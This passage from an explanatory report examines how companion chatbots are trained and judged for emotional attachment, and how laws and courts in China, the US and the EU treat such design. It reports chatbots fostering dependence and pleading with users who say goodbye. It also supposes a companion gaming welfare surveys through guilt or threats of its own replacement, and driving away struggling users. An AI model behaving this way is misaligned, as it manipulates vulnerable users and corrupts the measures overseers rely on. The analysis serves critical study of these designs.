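| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
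| Older Grok Fast | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The averages look mild because they include conversations without pressure. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. In one reply, Grok told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available.

Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training shapes the behaviour, and that companies could therefore change it. The inference is reasonable, but the companies also differ in their pre-training data, and the researchers did not train any models.

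The newest of these benchmarks covers far more than companionship. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, scored on more than 800 behaviours. In emotional conversations, the models often encouraged healthy coping. But they avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7 percent of cases and avoided pet names or endearments in 13.3 percent.

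The 1.7 percent figure probably represents one conversation out of 60, since each behaviour has six scenarios and there are ten models. The scenarios are stress tests, so the figures do not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. When the simulated user was a teenager, models gave emotional support without dependency-building markers 20 percentage points less often than with adults, which would be a difference of six conversations in 30.

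If models really behave well this rarely, a new rubric term may have little to reinforce. Suppose only 1.7 percent of a policy's replies avoid trying to prolong the conversation. Only about a quarter of groups of 16 sampled replies would then contain a good example. In the other groups, every reply would fail, so the term would give GRPO no training signal. Developers would do better to start with supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good replies.

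### Two judges, two lessons

The choice of judge can change what a model learns from these terms. Singh and colleagues had both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score every reply. The two ranked the eight models in almost the same order, which is reassuring because a Claude judge might have favoured Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52 percent of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9 percent that score.

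The researchers then made 24 comparisons between conversations with one kind of pressure and conversations without any. In 10 of them, the judges disagreed about whether the pressure had significantly increased the behaviour. In 7, one judge found that the behaviour rose and the other found that it fell.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a consistently stricter judge would not be a problem. Disagreement about which replies are better is more serious. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but the correlation averaged only 0.47 among conversations from the same model. The lower figure is more relevant to training, where the judge compares several replies from the same model.

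Using more judges may help. The original INTIMA ratings came from one judge, used once. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a study that repeated the ratings with three judges and took the most common rating. All three gave different ratings in about 1.6 percent of cases. But with only three possible ratings, two judges can easily agree by chance or make the same mistake.

### A target range for warmth

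Most rubrics for role-play give more reward for more emotional appeal. A developer could set a range for relationship-seeking behaviour instead and penalise replies outside it:

penalty = k × distance from the nearest end of the range

The penalty is zero inside the range. If the range ran from 0 to 0.3 on Kirk and colleagues' scale and k were 1, a reply at 0.5 would lose 0.2 in reward. A language-model judge could estimate where each reply falls on the scale, as GPT-4.1 did when the team compared 100 released models.

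To choose the range, the developer would have to decide how much attachment to accept. User ratings cannot guide this decision, because the dose people liked best in the four-week trial also made them most attached. The health results do not help either, since warmth had no detectable effect on them. A range ending at 0.3 would only just include the median model from 2025.

Another problem is that a company surveying its existing users might find a preference for warmth that its own product had helped to create. People who felt sadder about their conversations ending were also more likely to want AI companionship in future, and this link was stronger with warmer models.

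Keeping warmth within a range would also fail to address conversation topic, which affects reliance more. Warm models raised reliance by 2.7 points compared with cold ones, while talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Companion companies are unlikely to ban emotional conversations, and a ban would take away what many people come for.

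An average can also hide bad timing. A companion could be reserved all day and clingy only when the user says goodbye, and its average would still be within the range. A separate limit on replies to goodbyes would prevent this.

### Engagement as a fault alarm

A company can record engagement without rewarding it. Staff would leave conversation length, return visits and regenerations out of the reward and monitor them only for signs that something is wrong. If a new version doubled the number of three-hour sessions after midnight, staff would read a sample of the conversations, with suitable privacy protection, before releasing that version to more users. They would also investigate a sudden drop in engagement, since the chatbot might be broken.

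Some evidence supports treating heavy use as a warning. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a study that measured users' engagement and wellbeing at two points. People who used companions more intensely at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing later, after accounting for initial wellbeing. The same was true of using chatbots for companionship and of self-disclosure.

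The associations were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03, and barely statistically significant. Distress during the study could also have led people both to keep using a companion and to feel worse. This evidence justifies checking on heavy use but not penalising every long conversation. A reward for short sessions could teach a companion to be curt with someone who badly needs to talk.

It would be hard to keep using engagement only as an alarm and not as a reward. If managers choose between two finished versions by which one brings more people back, they are still selecting for engagement, even if no reward formula includes it. The design works only if it covers release decisions as well as training, so many companies would have to give up the measure most closely tied to their income.

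### How a welfare measure can be hacked

All these designs still reward an imperfect measure, and a policy can learn to exploit a measure of welfare just as it can exploit conversation length. For example, on the evening before the survey that asks whether the past week's time was well spent, a companion might reminisce about how much the user has grown and ask whether they agree, or mention that low scores could lead to its replacement. Both tactics would pressure the user to rate the week highly.

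No one has to program this, because training reinforces whatever replies precede better answers. Similarly, in simulations by Williams and colleagues, blocking one harmful behaviour led the model to learn another.

Surveys also miss people who leave. Suppose a companion has 80 contented users who would answer 8 out of 10 and 20 struggling users who would answer 3. The average is 7. If the companion becomes cold towards the struggling users and half of them quit, the average among those who remain rises to (80 × 8 + 10 × 3) / 90, or about 7.4. Nobody is happier, and ten people have lost their companion while they were struggling.

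The other designs have loopholes of their own:

- If users set goals, the companion can steer them towards easy ones, such as chatting about their day.
- If a detector counts phrases such as "I can't cope without you", the companion can change the subject before the user gets that far, leaving the dependence intact.
- If a judge rewards support for human ties, the companion can praise the user's friends in general terms while making itself available at exactly the time they usually meet.

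To help keep the survey a good measure of users' welfare, a company could run it outside the app, hide its timing from the model, and count people who left or did not answer. It could also keep some measures, such as sleep or time with friends, out of training. If survey answers improved but these measures did not, the survey would probably no longer measure welfare well.

Meta already compares two win rates to detect when a policy is exploiting its reward model, but that check protects a measure of engagement rather than the user. Even good held-out measures lose their value if developers keep choosing versions that score well on them. The safest check is an occasional randomised trial in which outside researchers compare the new version with the old one or with no companion.

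### Stated aims and published measurements

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI described an aim close to keeping engagement out of the reward. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

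OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may return every day to a chatbot they wish they used less. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI changed how it uses feedback, but its statement about the change gives no details, so outsiders cannot tell which signals remain in the reward.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing is, so that people return because Claude adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. The Claude models' low scores in Singh and colleagues' tests are consistent with this aim, but they do not show that the constitution caused the low scores.

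Meta and Chai, by contrast, have been open about wanting more engagement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide to emotional reliance that the company uses to train and test its models. The guide distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 followed the guide 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the August version. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of the guide became about 80 percent less common in real use.

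These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the guide, trained the model on it and built the automated test around it, so the 97 percent partly measures how well the model learned the company's own rubric. The improvement was much smaller in a more independent test, in which clinicians compared 507 replies and found 42 percent fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of cases across OpenAI's mental-health evaluations, so even experts differ about what a good reply is.

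OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had in spring 2025. The company warns that such rare cases are hard to detect and that the estimate may change. It measures what the model writes, but not whether these users later became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

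### Reward reports

A company could make its stated aims easier to check by publishing what it rewards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document for this purpose that developers would update for as long as a system is in use. It would record what the system optimises, why the developers chose that goal, and what evidence would make them reconsider. The researchers wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot.

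Companies already publish model cards, which describe a model's properties and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that these are too static for systems that keep learning from their users, and that they omit the reasons for choosing a particular goal. They give the example of traffic predictions, which lead to different routes depending on whether an app minimises travel time or fuel use. Similarly, two companion apps built on the same language model could turn out very differently if one rewarded long chats and the other rewarded users' progress towards their own goals.

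A useful report on a companion would need to answer at least these questions:

- Which signals raise or lower a reply's score, and by how much?
- Which measures decide whether a new version reaches users?
- Does the company follow up people who leave or who use the chatbot heavily?
- What has changed since the last report, and how did users' behaviour and wellbeing change afterwards?

The question about releases is essential because a company could truthfully report that engagement is not in its reward while still using engagement to choose between versions. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to disclose whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and whether a new release agrees with users more than the last one.

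*When Chatbots Accommodate* notes that companion platforms rarely disclose their reward structures, and that disclosed rewards often fail to predict how a chatbot behaves in use. Any disclosure should therefore include tests of the finished product, such as the audit of how companions respond to a goodbye. If a company claimed to reward graceful farewells but its characters still begged users to stay, outsiders would at least know that the reward was not working as intended or that the persona prompts were overriding it.

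## What do laws and courts say about designing for attachment?

A law on companion chatbots can limit what a company trains for, limit what the chatbot writes, or only require notices and age checks. Most rules in force in December 2026 concern notices, suicide prevention and children. China has gone furthest towards regulating the goals companies set for companion chatbots. US courts have let some claims about chatbot design go ahead without deciding them.

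### China's limits on a companion's goals

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI. The measures took effect on 15 July and apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

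Article 10 comes closest to regulating the training objective. According to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, providers may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or lead them into addiction or dependence. The article does not mention rewards or session length, so a company that uses session length as a training reward could argue that its goal is enjoyment.

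Regulators would then need evidence of what the company was trying to do. The measures require providers to review how their algorithms work and file those algorithms with the authorities. Large services must also submit a safety assessment covering training data, hours of use and users' ages, among other things. The required topics do not include the reward, but regulators can ask about other matters they consider important.

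Article 8 prohibits excessive pandering, emotional dependence and damage to users' real relationships, but it is unclear whether a regulator must prove all three. The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". If "and" is right, a companion could make a user dependent without breaking this rule, as long as it did not damage the user's real relationships. Article 8 separately prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

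Article 19 is more precise. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not use further conversation to hold them back. That appears to rule out many of the clingy replies in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit. However, the article does not specify whether an ordinary goodbye, such as "I'm off to bed", counts as asking to leave.

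The measures also require providers to give users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a more prominent warning to users who show signs of dependence. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They also need separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from chats, which could include much of what people tell a companion about their health or sex lives. A record of session length alone may not count as sensitive, so this rule might not stop a company from training on it.

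Chinese lawyers disagree about how much the measures will achieve. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a Chinese law firm's analysis by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat inducement by human-like AI as the core risk. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects them to move companies away from maximising immersion and excessive engagement. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) is more critical. It calls for better definitions of key concepts, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and protections based on mental condition as well as age.

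The fines are small. The usual maximum for a serious violation is 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, rising to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. At the $19.99 a month that Replika once charged for romantic labels, about 1,500 monthly subscriptions would cover the larger fine. The regulators' power to suspend new registrations or close the service is a greater threat to a company.

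Latham & Watkins consider it unlikely that China's measures apply to offshore providers. The measures should therefore cover MiniMax's Chinese app, Xingye, but probably not its overseas app, Talkie.

### The clause California dropped

California came close to regulating engagement directly in 2025. An early version of Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving minors "rewards" at unpredictable intervals or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Here, "rewards" meant things given to the user, such as an unexpected message of affection, not the numerical rewards used in training. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that legislators extended this requirement from minors to all users, then removed it.

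The purpose is clearest in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*. The committee gave the example of a chatbot sending an unprompted "I miss you" to someone who had stopped using the app. It blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning that puts short-term reactions ahead of wellbeing, and quoted a chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations encouraging a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The committee described this as a test of a chatbot but did not mention that the researchers had trained the model on feedback from simulated users.

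The clause would have applied to the chatbot's conduct, whatever caused it. It would probably have affected training too, because a company could hardly have claimed to be taking reasonable steps against encouraging engagement while rewarding its model for longer chats. But the clause was very broad, since a chatbot that suggested continuing a story tomorrow or practising Spanish every day would also have been encouraging use.

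The engagement clause was no longer in the bill by 4 September. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, still described the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks" but gave no reason for removing the clause. Trade groups had objected to the bill's definitions, audits and enforcement, but the objections quoted in the analyses do not mention the engagement clause. The campaign group Tech Oversight withdrew its support over the September amendments, but it did not list the clause's removal among its four main complaints, which were weaker notices, exemptions for products such as smart speakers, the loss of independent audits and a delay in reporting.

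The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a company to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and protect them from sexually explicit material. These requirements apply regardless of what the model was rewarded for in training.

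People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company left out three reminders to a child and the child was injured as a result, the company could owe at least $3,000. The family could not sue under the law over a companion trained to plead with the child at bedtime if the company had sent every reminder.

### What California did next

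A second California bill from 2025, AB 1064, dealt with engagement more narrowly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion that could foreseeably optimise engagement at the expense of its safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill the following year. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they halted it after child-safety and civil society groups criticised both its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature.

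Newsom signed the successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors and requires mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies may be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the bill, which first passed the Senate 39–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

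Even if the reward stays the same, a time limit prevents a model trained to prolong conversations from keeping a child chatting after the app closes. The model could still make the child eager to return the next day. The limit doesn't apply to adults. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so SB 1119 has probably had little effect on products yet.

### New York and federal law

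New York passed a chatbot law before California did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the two laws as having similar transparency and safety provisions. New York requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. These reminders also go to adults, unlike those in California's SB 243. New York's attorney general enforces its law, which does not address rewards or clingy replies.

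Congress appears to have passed no law specifically for companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, but it would still let companies train companions to encourage attachment in adults. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

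The older Federal Trade Commission Act is broader. It prohibits deceptive practices and unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A reward for session length could in principle be part of an unfair practice, but the Commission would have to prove the injury.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Neither Luka nor Chai received an order, although Chai had published an account of training chatbots for longer conversations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, testimony by bereaved parents helped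 prompt the inquiry.

The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published its findings. The Commission could learn from companies' answers which engagement measures they use in training and which they use only to choose between versions, but the inquiry itself does not require them to change either.

### The European ban on manipulation

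Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned any AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect.

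This rule overlaps with three of the four tests of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues identified: intent, covertness and harm. It does not depend on the fourth, the incentive in training. A company could break the rule because of a persona prompt even if it had never rewarded engagement, and a company that rewarded only engagement could comply if its companion did not manipulate anyone.

Harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The extra 82 seconds that people stayed after a hint in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would hardly qualify, but the Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, so months of lost sleep might. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but the list does not include loneliness. The maximum fine for violating either ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide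 annual turnover, whichever is higher, far above anything in the Chinese measures.

### Attachment as a product defect

Lawsuits can challenge design choices that no statute mentions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. According to a California State Senate press release, she claimed that the company used addictive design features and inappropriate material to draw him in.

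Garcia's central argument was that the app was a defective product. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer that was not careless can still be liable for an unreasonably dangerous design. The injured person must show that the defect helped to cause the injury and, in many states, that a safer design was feasible. A companion trained without a reward for engagement could be that safer design. To show that it would have been safer, a plaintiff would need evidence like the comparison of models before and after reward training. Outsiders seldom get such evidence, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records.

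Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

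That line is hard to draw for a companion. An age check is clearly part of the app, and a character's declaration of love is expression. A training reward that makes such declarations more common is a design choice, but it affects users only through what the character writes. The court did not resolve this difficulty, and because it was deciding a motion to dismiss, it assessed the legal argument but not the facts.

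Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms are not public. One of the Texas cases involved a 17-year-old with autism. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, his companion chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and spoke against his parents when they tried to limit his use.

Adam Raine's parents brought a similar claim against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied causing his death, and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The causation defence would matter in many companion cases, because a suicide usually has several causes and a jury must decide whether the design was one of them. No US jury appears to have decided whether designing a chatbot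 for attachment is a defect.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after settling with Garcia and the other families. Its chief executive referred to legal and regulatory "headwinds" without singling out the lawsuits as the cause.

A Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to seek a share of the available money. States can usually continue cases that enforce public safety or consumer protection laws.

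If the court approves the December sale of the platform, the buyer will probably acquire it free of most earlier claims, so someone harmed before the sale might have no claim against the new owner. The new owner would have to comply with current law, but SB 243 would not stop it from training the characters to prolong users' sessions.

### A company that trains on session length

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot with GRPO, using predicted session length as the reward. The company sends every required notice on time, has an approved procedure for suicidal users and admits only adults. After training, the chatbot often hints at a secret when a user says goodbye.

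| Rule | Does the company break it? | What it mainly regulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | No | Notices, suicide procedures and protection of minors |
| California SB 1119 | No, unless minors use the service | Time limits and safety for minors |
| New York's companion law | No | Notices and suicide procedures |
| China's measures, Article 10 | Possibly, if regulators can show that dependence is a goal | The service's goals |
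| China's measures, Article 19 | Yes, if the goodbye counts as a request to leave | Conduct when users leave |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if the hints manipulate users and significant harm is likely | Conduct and its effects |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Possibly, if the injury is substantial or the company misled users | Business practices |
| US product liability | Unsettled, and only after an injury | Design |

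So the company could comply with all three state laws while its training made the companion harder to leave. Article 19 would be its clearest problem, but only if it operated in China. If the model had instead learned to stretch out its stories, without dropping hints when users said goodbye, Article 19 would not apply either.

If a company advertised a companion that puts users' wellbeing first, but its records showed that it rewarded only session length in training, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to argue that it had deceived users. That could be easier than proving that the training had injured them. A company that openly advertised the most absorbing companion on the market would avoid this argument.

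### Free expression, adult choice and enforcement

US law strongly protects fiction, including interactive fiction. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A law against companions that express jealousy or beg users to stay would face a similar challenge, because it would restrict what characters can say.

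A legal limit on training rewards might be easier to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A reward for session length seems closer to those algorithms than to an author's decision about a character. A rubric for narrative appeal reflects a view of what makes a good story, so it would probably get more protection. These are predictions, because *Moody* did not concern companion chatbots.

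Laws aimed at addictive design can also restrict more than lawmakers intend. The day Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed a law requiring social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or exclude those users. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto, arguing that the law's definition was so broad that it amounted to a ban and would cut young people off from essential information.

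Objections that these rules restrict users' choices are strongest when the users are adults. A ban on virtual partners for children leaves adults free to have them, but California's dropped clause applied to everyone, including people who wanted a more absorbing companion. Rules like Article 19 are easier to reconcile with adult choice because they protect users who have already decided to leave.

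The trade groups that opposed SB 243 asked whether a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs", and whether a model that remembers earlier questions is sustaining a relationship. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that general assistants can also foster harmful attachment, and that remembering past conversations is part of how relationships form. The trade groups also wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, arguing that private lawsuits could punish a company for a glitch that delayed one notice.

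SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, and Tech Oversight warned that companies can easily ignore the signs. Stricter age checks would require more personal information from everyone, including adults who may not want records of their romantic role-play linked to their identity.

A rule on rewards would be the hardest to enforce because companies could get the same effect in other ways. If a law banned session length as a reward, a developer could instead use a judge that predicts whether the user will want to continue, or use session length to choose which version of the model to release. A regulator would need access to the reward model, the judge's instructions and the release decisions to detect this. The regulator could check a rule about goodbyes much more easily, by opening the app and trying to leave.
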